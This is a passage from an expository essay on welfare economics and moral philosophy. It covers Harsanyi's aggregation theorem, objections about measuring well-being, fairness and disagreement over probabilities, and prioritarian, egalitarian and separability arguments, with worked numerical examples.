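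Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe an argument for equal weights that doesn't use an imaginary observer. It assumes that we can compare levels of well-being between people, and that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level. The theorem then implies that Ann and Bob have the same utility function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. This argument is simpler, but it too relies on comparisons that some economists reject.

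The political philosopher John Rawls used a thought experiment much like Harsanyi's but reached a different conclusion. He held that people who did not know their place in society should not rely on probabilities and should instead choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find his reasons for excluding probabilities weak. Harsanyi's observer does not need evidence that she has an equal chance of being anyone, because the equal chances represent impartiality. But one can still ask what her attitude to risk has to do with how well people's lives go.

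### Do the utilities measure well-being?

The utilities in Harsanyi's sum describe how people rank gambles, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, which is how good people's lives are for them. Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not connected the two, and Weymark later worked out the objection in detail. Choices between gambles do not show whether equal steps in utility are equal gains in well-being. Fleurbaey and colleagues show, for example, that if each person's well-being were the cube of their utility, Harsanyi's social ranking would be based on a weighted sum of the cube roots of well-being, which is not what classical utilitarians had in mind.

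Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a case where each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or the first could have 10 and the second 0. Total well-being is the same, but the square roots add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so with equal weights the equal outcome is better. Someone with this utility function is also cautious, and would rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. The theorem thus ties society's attitude to inequality in well-being to individuals' attitude to risk in well-being. If people are neutral about that risk, social value is a sum of well-being, but if they are cautious, gains to worse-off people count for more, as in prioritarianism.

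Broome replies that gambles are a natural way to measure how much better one outcome is than another. For agent 2 in the running example, three chances of rising from B to C balance one chance of falling from B to A, so it seems natural to call the loss three times as large as the gain. Broome compares this to weighing objects in a pan balance. We could record the cube of each object's weight in kilograms, but kilograms are more natural because weights in kilograms add up when we put objects together.

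Weymark answers that naturalness is a good reason for choosing a scale to describe behavior, but not for choosing one to use in ethics. He seems right. If well-being has a size of its own, agent 2 may just dislike risk, and a scale based on its choices would then overstate how bad the fall to A is. Broome himself concedes that it sounds implausible at first for an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being to be exactly as good as keeping what one has.

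Greaves questions whether well-being had a definite size to begin with. She imagines people moving cubic boxes. They can easily tell which of two boxes is bigger, but whether one is "twice as big" as another has no definite answer until they decide whether to compare sides, faces or volumes. She thinks talk of well-being was similar before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better, but nothing settled which measure of the difference they meant. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make the term precise, then proved that utilitarianism is true when we understand it that way. Greaves admits that he should have said he was doing this.

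This is a good defense of Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but it will not persuade someone who prefers another measure of well-being. Health economists, for instance, sometimes measure it by asking how many years in a poor state are as good as one year in a good state. This method has its own questionable assumption, that well-being adds up over time, but someone who uses the method can accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still deny that social value is a sum of well-being.

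Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant Sen an independent measure of well-being and try to prove that it must match the utilities anyway. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this person can extend the ranking to gambles without violating Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Among sure outcomes it also follows the sum of well-being. So if zᵢ is person i's well-being and fᵢ(zᵢ) is that person's weighted utility, there must be an increasing function f such that

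f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ)

for all the available combinations of well-being. When these vary continuously and people's levels can move separately, the only solutions are straight lines with a common slope. The square-root case illustrates the problem with curved functions. Adding well-being makes 5 and 5 exactly as good as 10 and 0, while adding square roots makes it better, so no single ranking can do both. Utility and well-being must therefore match, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Anybody else who accepts Harsanyi's premises then has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, although Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights may be unequal.

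The proof assumes that a utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles. This has much the same effect as assuming that people are neutral about risk to their well-being, which the proof never does directly. If people are cautious about risks to their well-being, a utilitarian who simply adds up well-being cannot both follow expected utility theory and respect everyone's shared preferences over gambles, and so must give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that the serious way to resist their conclusion is to argue that his premises are wrong for a society, as other critics have done.

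### One prize and a coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi. His objection applies to any good that two people cannot share. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Bob need equally. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, so let each outcome have social value v. Tossing a coin then has an expected value of ½v + ½v = v, so under the axioms it is no better than giving the dose to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Diamond concluded that independence may be a sound requirement for one person's choices but not for society's.

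People who agree with him can rank gambles by how fairly they distribute prospects. If the medicine is worth 1 to whoever gets it, each patient has an expected payoff of ½ under the coin toss. The product of these expected payoffs is ¼, compared with 0 if the nurse simply gives Ann the dose. Ranking gambles by this product satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates independence. But suppose Ann wins the toss. Before handing her the medicine, the nurse again has to choose between giving her the dose and tossing a coin, and the rule again ranks the toss higher. To avoid tossing forever, the nurse needs a rule that depends on whether Bob has already had his chance, and not only on the prospects that remain.

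A different response keeps the axioms and describes the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because an official picked her" are then different outcomes, and the first can have a higher value. The social ranking can therefore favor tossing the coin without violating independence. For this to fit with ex ante Pareto, the unfairness must also be bad for somebody, presumably Bob, even if he does not mind it. Broome has defended a view like this. But almost any pattern of choices satisfies independence if we can add detail to the outcomes whenever we like, so a defender has to explain which details count.

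The alternative is to judge only by results. Whether or not anyone tosses a coin, one patient gets the medicine and the other doesn't. On this view a toss is useful for practical reasons, such as preventing officials from favoring their friends, but it has no value in itself. If this view is right, the example doesn't count against Harsanyi's premises.

However, some people who judge by results also care about inequality, which gives them reason to reject ex ante Pareto. They disagree with the first step of the fruit proof. In the correlated gamble, Ann and Bob both get something they like or both get coconuts. In the anti-correlated gamble, one of them always gets a coconut while the other gets something better. If equality in the final result matters, the correlated gamble can be better even though each person is indifferent between the two.

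Adding a mirror image of A, with payoffs (0, 10), to the running example shows how far this disagreement can go. A fair coin toss between A and its mirror image gives each agent an expected payoff of 5, so both prefer it to C, which gives them 4 each. But an observer who ranks C above both A and its mirror image knows that, however the coin lands, she will consider the outcome worse than C. Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, whose work Greaves cites among the objections to ex ante Pareto, argue that we should decide as we would with full information. On that principle, the observer should choose C.

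Her choice would be consistent, but it would go against what both agents want. That is a considerable drawback if the aim is to find a law they can accept, since both would choose the coin toss over C. It may be less of a drawback for a government that has to justify the result afterwards to whoever lost.

### When people disagree about the odds

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Suppose instead that Ann thinks there is a 75% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 25% chance, and they bet $10 on it. Assume for simplicity that each of them values every dollar equally. Ann expects to gain 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = $5, and so does Bob. But whatever the weather, one will win exactly what the other loses. They would even pay a bookmaker $1 each to arrange the bet, although together they would then be certain to lose $2. If we apply ex ante Pareto to their preferences, the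 bet is an improvement.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for contradictory reasons, spurious unanimity. His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-changing neighbor. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life it considers backward. Another group wants it because it expects only a little extra trade, which would make life easier without threatening the traditions it values. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

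Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for a ranking, and that people's preferences alone are not such reasons. If the observer has to rely on the individuals' reasons and those reasons conflict, the individuals' agreement does not settle the question. The observer does not have to oppose the bridge either. Mongin does not claim that anyone in the example is irrational, since people can reason well from their own beliefs and still disagree about facts.

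Harsanyi's theorem also fails when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, and Bob thinks the opposite. Ann would rather receive a prize if it rains than if it stays dry. If the prize makes no difference to Bob, ex ante Pareto requires society to share Ann's preference, and so to treat rain as more likely. By the same argument, a prize for Bob that makes no difference to Ann requires society to treat dry weather as more likely, and no single set of probabilities can meet both requirements.

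Broome calls the general result the probability agreement theorem. If each person has some pair of outcomes that only they care about, and both individuals and society follow expected utility theory, then strong Pareto can hold only if everyone has the same probabilities. Weaker versions of Pareto are only slightly less restrictive. Mongin showed in 1995 that under suitable conditions they lead to a form of dictatorship, in which society has to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

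An obvious remedy is to combine people's beliefs and their utilities separately, for example by averaging the probabilities and adding the utilities. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse discovered a difficulty with this, which Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss. Suppose Ann and Bob can have dessert, either ice cream or pie. Ann values ice cream at 10 and pie at 0, and is 90% sure that dessert will be ice cream. Bob values pie at 10 and ice cream at 0, and is 90% sure that it will be pie. Each expects 9 from dessert, for a total of 18. If going without is worth 7 to each of them, dessert is better by 18 to 14. If we instead list ice cream and pie as separate possibilities, the average probability of each is 50% and each has a total utility of 10, so the expected total for dessert is only 10. Going without is now better, although neither person's beliefs or tastes have changed.

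In this case the finer description is surely better, because the total of 18 includes two expectations that cannot both come true. But we can usually divide possibilities further, and there may be no natural place to stop.

Mongin considers restricting ex ante Pareto to cases where people agree about both probabilities and utilities. This avoids the impossibility result, but he shows that even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. Suppose an urn contains 10% white balls and 90% black ones. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks this only 10% likely, because the other person would have to have drawn a white one too. Someone who has drawn a black ball thinks it 90% likely. If both answer 10%, the observer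 can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even, and she should reject the judgement on which they agree. Ann and Bob would reach the same conclusion as the observer if they heard each other's answers, but disagreements that come from different starting assumptions are harder to resolve.

A cleaner way to save the theorem is to apply it to what is good for people instead of what they prefer, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, following Broome. We would then use one set of probabilities, presumably those that the evidence best supports, to judge how good each prospect is for Ann and for Bob. Under any such set, the bet on the weather cannot be good for both of them, so ex ante Pareto no longer supports it. This reading seems right for judging which outcome is best, but it is less helpful for predicting what Ann and Bob will agree to, because they will decide by their own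 beliefs.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, studied that second question in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for a machine that acts on behalf of several people with different beliefs. He asked what plan the machine must follow if no other plan is better for one of them and worse for none, when each person judges the plans by their own beliefs. Such a plan maximises a weighted sum of each person's expected utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the expectations come from different beliefs, and this changes how the machine must act once it has made some observations. If person i started with weight wᵢ and gave probability Pᵢ(h) to the observations h that the machine has actually made, the machine must from then on act as if that person's weight were

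wᵢ × Pᵢ(h).

Influence shifts toward the people whose beliefs better predicted the observations. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, Bob thinks there is a 20% chance, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, Ann's weight becomes four times Bob's. If both keep their predictions for the next day, regardless of the first day's weather, and it rains again, her weight becomes 16 times his.

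An example shows why Ann and Bob would both want this. Suppose the machine has a cake to divide, and each person's utility is the share they get. An equal split gives each of them a utility of ½. If the machine instead gives Ann the whole cake when it rains and Bob the whole cake when it doesn't, each of them expects 0.8. Both prefer the second plan, so an equal split is not Pareto efficient when judged by their own beliefs.

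This is the same bet as the one on the weather, now written into the machine's instructions. By Mongin's argument, both people favoring the plan is no reason to think it better, and someone who cares about the final shares will probably think it worse. Both would still sign it, because each expects the machine to end up mostly serving their interests, and at least one of them is badly mistaken.

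## What a sum ignores about who gets what

Whatever the weather, the plan that Ann and Bob both prefer gives the whole cake to one of them, and the total utility is the same as if they had split it equally. To set aside problems of measurement, we assume from here on that agents' payoffs are in comparable units. Even then, a sum treats (10, 0) and (5, 5) as equally good, though many people think the second is better.

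### Transfers that leave the total unchanged

Economists express this view with the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, an outcome improves when a better-off agent loses some well-being, a worse-off agent gains the same amount, the gap between them shrinks, and no one else is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the example of moving from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5), where the first agent passes 3 units to the second. The total is 42 both times, so ranking outcomes by their plain sum violates the principle.

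Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* uses a weaker version, which requires only that such a transfer never make things worse. The plain sum meets this requirement because it ignores inequality. A rule that adds the squares of payoffs has the worse fault of favoring inequality, and it fails the requirement. It scores (10, 0) at 100 and (5, 5) at 50, so it favors giving everything to one agent.

The principle covers only transfers that leave the total unchanged. In the running example, moving from A to B takes four points from agent 1 and gives three to agent 2. Someone can therefore accept Pigou–Dalton and still choose A. To prefer B, they must also be willing to give up some of the total for a better distribution, and they have to decide how much.

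### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss at one time for a larger gain at another, as when they endure a painful visit to the dentist to prevent worse pain later. John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, and that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added in 1974 that a person sacrificed for others gets nothing in return, although "his is the only life he has". A year with a utility of 10 helps make up for a year with a utility of 0 in the same person's life, but it does not compensate a different person who gets the 0.

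Rawls's description fits Harsanyi's impartial observer, who chooses between societies as if she were choosing between lives of her own. But people can argue for adding up utilities without appealing to this observer. The online essay *separateness of persons*, which the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, therefore considers three versions of the objection that might apply to utilitarianism itself.

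In one version, critics say it is wrong to impose a loss on someone without compensation. But anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated losses, and so does Rawls, whose principles place considerable burdens on the rich. The people who would benefit also have only one life each. And we can make such trade-offs without imagining society as one large person. A contribution to *Reading Nozick* (1981) points out that we need only believe, for instance, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one. These replies show that some trade-offs between people are acceptable, but not whether equal gains should always count equally.

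Another version of the objection says that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Suppose Connie has one dose of antivenom and two poisoned patients. If she feels no more torn than she would between a $20 bill and two tens, she has missed something important. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare as a separate good. Connie should then feel pulled both ways and regret the death she could not prevent, just as an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourn the one she lost. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell turns the objection into an argument for adding. He argues that a theory fully respects separate persons only if it counts the torture of five people as five times as bad as the torture of one. The argument is good, but it does not settle what we should add. Any rule that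 gives each person's suffering its own value and adds up those values passes the same test, even if the values are not proportional to utility.

The last version rejects adding small benefits together. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that a great many viewers are enjoying. Most people would interrupt the broadcast, however many are watching. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, suggested that we favor Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, and that we can explain this preference without giving up adding benefits together.

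Parfit also showed what can go wrong if we refuse to add up different people's benefits. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, we could face this choice once for each person. Everyone would gain one year if we always chose the year, but about two if we always chose the minutes, so the principle leaves everyone worse off. One could still accept it for a single choice, but the value of an extra minute does not seem to depend on how often we have made the choice before.

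### The utility monster and diminishing returns

Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets more utility from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximizing the sum would require giving the monster everything. Parfit doubted that we can imagine such a creature, since its life would have to be millions of times better than that of anyone we know.

In a milder example from Moulin, five people share an office and have to choose one music program. Their utilities are 10, 6, 6, 5 and 3 for a program they like, and 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 for one they don't. A program that only the first two like has a total of 18, while one that only the second, third and fifth like has a total of 16. Choosing the higher total gives the office a program that three of the five dislike, because the first person cares so much about music.

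Utilitarians usually reply that resources have diminishing returns, so a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the wealth. Suppose instead that two agents share 100 units of a resource, and each agent's utility is the square root of their share. Equal shares give a total of about 14.1, while giving everything to one agent gives only 10. Maximizing total utility therefore favors equal shares of resources, although equality has no value of its own in the sum.

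This reply is strong when people benefit from resources in similar ways, and it supports a good deal of redistribution in practice, but it is weaker when they differ. Suppose agent 1 gets m√x from a share of x, while agent 2 still gets √x. The total is highest when an extra unit would add the same amount to either agent's utility, so agent 1 must have m² times as much as agent 2. If m is 2, agent 1 gets 80 units and agent 2 gets 20, for utilities of about 17.9 and 4.5. If m is 10, agent 1 gets about 99 units. Diminishing returns stop agent 1 from taking everything, but agent 1 still gets more because of an advantage that would have left it better off even with equal shares. For the same reason, maximizing the total gives less to someone whose illness halves what they get from each resource.

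The reply does not apply when we compare utilities directly, because the payoffs in (10, 0) and (5, 5) already include any diminishing returns. Moving a unit of utility from one agent to another adds nothing to the total. A utilitarian can say that our preference for (5, 5) is a mistake, since we have no everyday experience of dividing units of utility and may be thinking of something like money, which would do more good if people shared it. This probably explains part of the preference. But many people would also choose two decent lives over one wonderful life and one empty one, and in that case they are comparing the lives themselves, not amounts of money.

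### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit set out an alternative in a 1991 lecture. He proposed that benefits matter more the worse off the people are who receive them. Philosophers now call this view prioritarianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as ranking outcomes by

g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ),

where wᵢ is person i's well-being and g is strictly concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. If g is the square root, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, and raising someone from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Social value is still a sum, but not a sum of the agents' utilities, so additivity fails.

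Prioritarianism is a family of rules, because g can be slightly or strongly curved. Moulin asks which functions g give the same ranking after we multiply everyone's payoffs by the same positive number. They are positive powers of the payoff, logarithms, and negative powers with a minus sign in front. The weak Pigou–Dalton principle rules out powers above 1. The table shows the three laws' scores in the running example under some of the remaining rules.

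| What we add up | A (10, 0) | B (6, 3) | C (4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 10 | 9 | 8 | A |
| Square roots | 3.16 | 4.18 | 4 | B |
| Logarithms | −∞ | 2.89 | 2.77 | B |
| −1/payoff | −∞ | −0.5 | −0.5 | B and C tie |
| −1/payoff² | −∞ | −0.139 | −0.125 | C |

Logarithms and negative powers fall without limit as a payoff approaches 0, so A comes last under these rules. Even a slight curve changes the winner, since B overtakes A once the power drops below about 0.86. Square roots also change the music chosen for the office, where the program that pleases three people wins by 7.63 to 7.61.

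Parfit introduced the view with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. In the city, where the second child can get treatment, the children's levels are 20 and 10. In the suburbs they are 25 and 9. The sum is higher in the suburbs, 34 to 30, but Nagel thought that moving to the city would be the egalitarian decision. The suburbs still come out ahead if we add square roots, by 8 to 7.63, or logarithms. The city wins if we add −1/payoff, but only by a tiny margin. A parent who chooses the city for prioritarian reasons is therefore giving the worse-off child a great deal of extra weight.

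We could also define each person's "well-being" as the square root of the old number, which would turn the prioritarian ranking into a plain sum. Broome has used this point to question whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a measure of well-being should be plausible in its own right, before we know which moral ranking it will produce. If we have such a measure, the two views rank some outcomes differently.

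Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a more serious problem, which turns the separateness objection against prioritarians. Anandi has an even chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment, and her doctor must choose a treatment before anyone knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave her with 2 or 10. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second. But if we take the expected square root of her well-being, the first scores 2.32 and the second 2.29, so the doctor should choose the treatment that is worse for Anandi on average. It is hard to see what could justify this when nobody else is involved.

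Suppose instead that Bernard will develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. We can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. It seems reasonable to help Bernard, because he would otherwise be much worse off than Chimwala. The prioritarian formula gives the same answer for one person's possible futures as for two people with competing claims. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians, too, neglect the distinction between persons.

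Some prioritarians reply that the extra weight applies only when people's interests conflict. Others apply g to each person's expected well-being, so that Anandi gets the treatment with the better average. This second rule can favor a prospect that is certain to turn out worse, by prioritarian standards, than the alternative. When g is the square root, for example, the rule favors the earlier coin toss between A and its mirror image, (0, 10), over C.

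### Measures that compare people with each other

Prioritarians care how well off each person is, whether or not anybody else is better off. Parfit compared being badly off to being at high altitude, where breathing is just as hard even if nobody is lower down. Egalitarians care about the differences in how well off people are.

A rank-weighted measure gives more weight to people who are worse off. With three people, we might multiply the lowest well-being by 3, the middle by 2 and the highest by 1, and add the results. Economists call this a generalized Gini rule. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with Able, Baker and Rick, Able can gain 4 if Baker loses 10.

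| | Able | Baker | Rick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick at 70, no change | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Rick at 70, change | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| Rick at 10, no change | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| Rick at 10, change | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

When Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off, so Able's gain adds 12 to the score and outweighs Baker's loss of 10. When Rick is at 10, Able ranks in the middle, and the same gain adds only 8. The change is an improvement only in the first case, although it doesn't affect Rick in either. Able's contribution to social value depends on how well off Rick is, so we cannot calculate it separately and add it to the others.

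Another egalitarian approach subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. Any prioritarian ranking can also be written this way. Under the square-root rule, for example, outcome A is as good as giving each agent 2.5, for a total of 5. Since A's actual total is 10, its penalty is 5. The same calculation gives B a penalty of about 0.26 and C a penalty of 0. The resulting scores are 5, about 8.74 and 8, which put the outcomes in the same order as the sum of square roots does. Egalitarians and prioritarians can therefore rank all outcomes the same way but disagree about why one is better than another.

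Parfit's levelling-down objection is about those reasons. Suppose agent 1 has 6 and agent 2 has 3, and an accident reduces agent 1 to 3. The accident removes the inequality but makes agent 1 worse off and agent 2 no better off. If inequality is bad in itself, the accident must have made things better in at least one respect, which Parfit thought many people would find absurd. Most egalitarians agree that the accident is bad overall. They can give the total enough weight that a loss which benefits nobody never counts as an overall improvement, as is already true of the Gini rule, but they still have to say that the accident did some good.

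One possible answer is that inequality is bad for the people who have less. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, considers people on both sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it. The answer implies that Europeans would have become better off if people in America, whom they knew nothing about, had become worse off, which is hard to believe.

The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a better reply. He says the objection depends on the idea that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, and he offers a counterexample. A woman can conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will be happy. If she doesn't wait, the outcome is worse, but it isn't worse for either child, because the first would otherwise never have existed and the second never exists. The example casts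 serious doubt on that idea, but it does not show that equality can make an outcome better without benefiting anyone, and the accident still looks like a plain loss.

### Why separability leads to a sum

The Gini rule violates separability, the condition that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Prioritarian rules and the plain sum satisfy it. Marcus Fleming showed in 1952 that a separable ranking must be based on a sum of some kind, and Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman later proved more general results. These results use no probabilities, unlike Harsanyi's theorem about gambles.

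Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with three people. Ann eats only apples, Bob only bananas and Cat only coconuts, and it is always better for any of them to have more. We also assume that the ranking is complete and consistent, and that small changes in what people have never cause jumps in value. We can then build a scale for social value in four steps:

1. Choose a small amount of apple for Ann. Giving her this amount when she has nothing adds one unit of value.
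2. Find the amount of banana that would be exactly as good to give to Bob, starting from nothing. Then find the further amount that would again be as good as Ann's first apple, and so on. Mark off Cat's coconuts in the same way, and use Bob's first step to mark off the rest of Ann's apples.
3. Take one step away from Bob and give one to Cat. Losing Bob's step is as bad as giving Ann her first step is good, and Cat's step is as good as Ann's, so the loss and the gain cancel out. By separability, they cancel out no matter how much fruit anyone else has.
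4. Repeat such exchanges until Ann has all the steps. If Ann started with 2, Bob with 3 and Cat with 4, the outcome is as good as one in which Ann has 9 and the others have nothing.

We can convert any outcome into one of this form. Ann is better off with more steps, so the outcome with more steps is better. The social value of an outcome is Ann's number plus Bob's plus Cat's. The proof needs at least three people. With only two, any choice that pits one against the other affects everyone, so separability doesn't apply.

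The steps measure moral value, and they need not be equal amounts of well-being. If social value is the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, Ann's steps could end at 1, 4, 9 and 16 units of well-being, each longer than the last. The theorem therefore supports prioritarianism as much as utilitarianism. Deriving the plain sum requires a further premise, such as that whenever two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, the person with more to gain should prevail. Someone who accepts Pigou–Dalton will reject this premise, because it treats a transfer from rich to poor as making no difference when the poor person gains as much well-being as the rich person loses.

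The best-known argument for separability comes from Parfit, who was criticising the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since a child with a decent life might still lower the average over all of history. Parfit thought Egyptology was obviously irrelevant to such a decision. The Gini rule faces the same difficulty if we suppose that Rick, in the table above, died 4,000 years ago. Separability is also practical because it lets us ignore people whom our choice cannot affect. Without it, as Moulin notes, we would have to define exactly whose utilities count before we could solve even a small problem of division.

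Temkin thinks that unaffected people sometimes matter. He imagines space travelers who can divert an asteroid full of valuable minerals to a planet. In one case its inhabitants are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in another they are much worse off. The inhabitants themselves are equally well off in both cases and would gain the same amount. Temkin believes that the travelers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second case. Prioritarians answer that the benefit is equally valuable in both cases, and that in the first we merely regret being unable to send the asteroid to someone who needs it more.

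To reject separability, one has to believe that how much people have compared with others matters even when the comparison makes no difference to how anyone's life goes. If people suffer because others have more, their suffering lowers their own well-being, so a separable rule already takes it into account. Rejecting separability is most plausible for people who take part in the same arrangement. If three partners do the same work, whether the division between the first two is fair may well depend on what the third receives. The comparison need not include people outside the arrangement, such as the Egyptians, but someone has to decide who the partners are.

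### Agents who care about one another

So far each payoff has described how things go for one agent. But agents often care about each other, and their utilities then overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agents' personal payoffs. Agent 2 is selfish and has utility p₂, while agent 1 is an altruist with utility p₁ + a·p₂, where a measures how much agent 1 cares about agent 2. The sum of their utilities is

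p₁ + (1 + a)·p₂.

The sum counts the selfish agent's payoff 1 + a times and the altruist's once. In the running example, this is equivalent to multiplying agent 2's payoffs by 1 + a, so B has the highest total when a is between 1/3 and 1, and C does when a is above 1. When a is ½, the totals are 10 for A, 10.5 for B and 10 for C. But agent 1's utility, which includes its concern for agent 2, is 10 under A and only 7.5 under B. Agent 1's concern for agent 2 therefore leads the sum to select B, even though agent 1 still prefers A.

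Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, describes a similar case and argues that we should add up personal welfare instead. A sum of welfare already gives the selfish agent full weight, so adding the altruist's concern counts the same welfare again. The extra counting cancels out if both agents care about each other equally. Unequal concern skews the sum, and in a larger group it gives more weight to people whom many others care about than to people with few friends.

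Harsanyi would have excluded all preferences about how other people fare, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences. Ng thinks this goes too far. A mother whose child dies suffers terribly, and her grief is part of her own welfare, so counting it along with the child's loss is not double counting. Suppose either a woman with no close friends or one with a large and loving family must die, and a lottery will decide which. Ng says most people would hope that the second survives, other things being equal, because her death would cause more grief.

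Ng therefore separates people's feelings about others' welfare from a concern for others that does not affect their own welfare. To show that the second exists, he imagines a devil who forces you to press one of two buttons. One gives you a blissful life and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you a very slightly less blissful life and everyone else a pleasant one. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt cannot spoil your bliss. Most people would press the second button although it is worse for them. Ng thinks a sum should include feelings about others but leave out this concern.

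The opposite view is that a group should respect its members' preferences, whatever they are about. An altruist gets part of what she wants whenever the group helps someone she cares about, so it may seem right to give her personal payoff less weight. But people can then gain by caring less about others, or by pretending to. If agent 1 hid its concern for agent 2, the group would choose A, which agent 1 prefers. This incentive problem does not show which outcome is best, but a group that wants honest reports from its members cannot ignore it.

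Envy and spite make it harder to include every preference. Suppose agent 1 is selfish and agent 2 resents agent 1's success, with utility p₂ − e·p₁. The sum becomes (1 − e)·p₁ + p₂, so agent 2's envy reduces the weight of agent 1's payoff. In the running example, C has the highest total once e is above ½, and the envious agent gets its favorite outcome. If e is above 1, any loss to agent 1 that doesn't lower agent 2's payoff raises the total. Harsanyi's rule avoids this result, but Ng's does so only in part, because an envious person's distress and a spiteful person's pleasure are real feelings and count as welfare.

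Leaving out concern for others can also conflict with what everyone wants. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives a simple example. Two parents can split the price of an expensive toy. The child would gain 10, and paying half would cost each parent 9. Each parent cares as much about the child as about themselves, but does not care about the other parent. Each parent therefore counts a gain of 10 and a loss of 9, so both want to buy the toy, and so does the child. But their personal payoffs add up to 10 − 9 − 9 = −8, so someone who judges by that sum has to call the purchase a mistake.

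This has some merit, since each parent ignores what the toy costs the other. The problem cannot arise in a deal that affects only two people, as long as neither cares more about the other than about themselves. If one accepts a personal loss, the other must be gaining at least as much. With three or more people, a unanimous agreement can reduce the total of their personal payoffs even though it raises each person's utility.

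## When an efficient joint strategy leaves no agent worse off than having no law

Each agent decides whether to accept the joint strategy with the highest total payoff by comparing its payoff under the law with its payoff under no law. Payoffs now include everything the agent cares about. A law can leave every agent at least as well off as having no law and still seem unfair to many people.

### Laws that improve on a guarantee

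Shoham and Tennenholtz give a general test for whether accepting a law is rational. They choose a number that describes how well an agent can do in a game, and compute it first with all actions available and then with only the actions the law permits. The law is rational by that measure if the number rises. One such number is the maximin value, the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

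The main example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −3. If both defect, each gets −2. An agent that cooperates risks −3, while one that defects gets at least −2, so the maximin value is −2. A law against defecting raises it to 1. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a joint strategy from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Both agents therefore do better under the law than they probably would without it.

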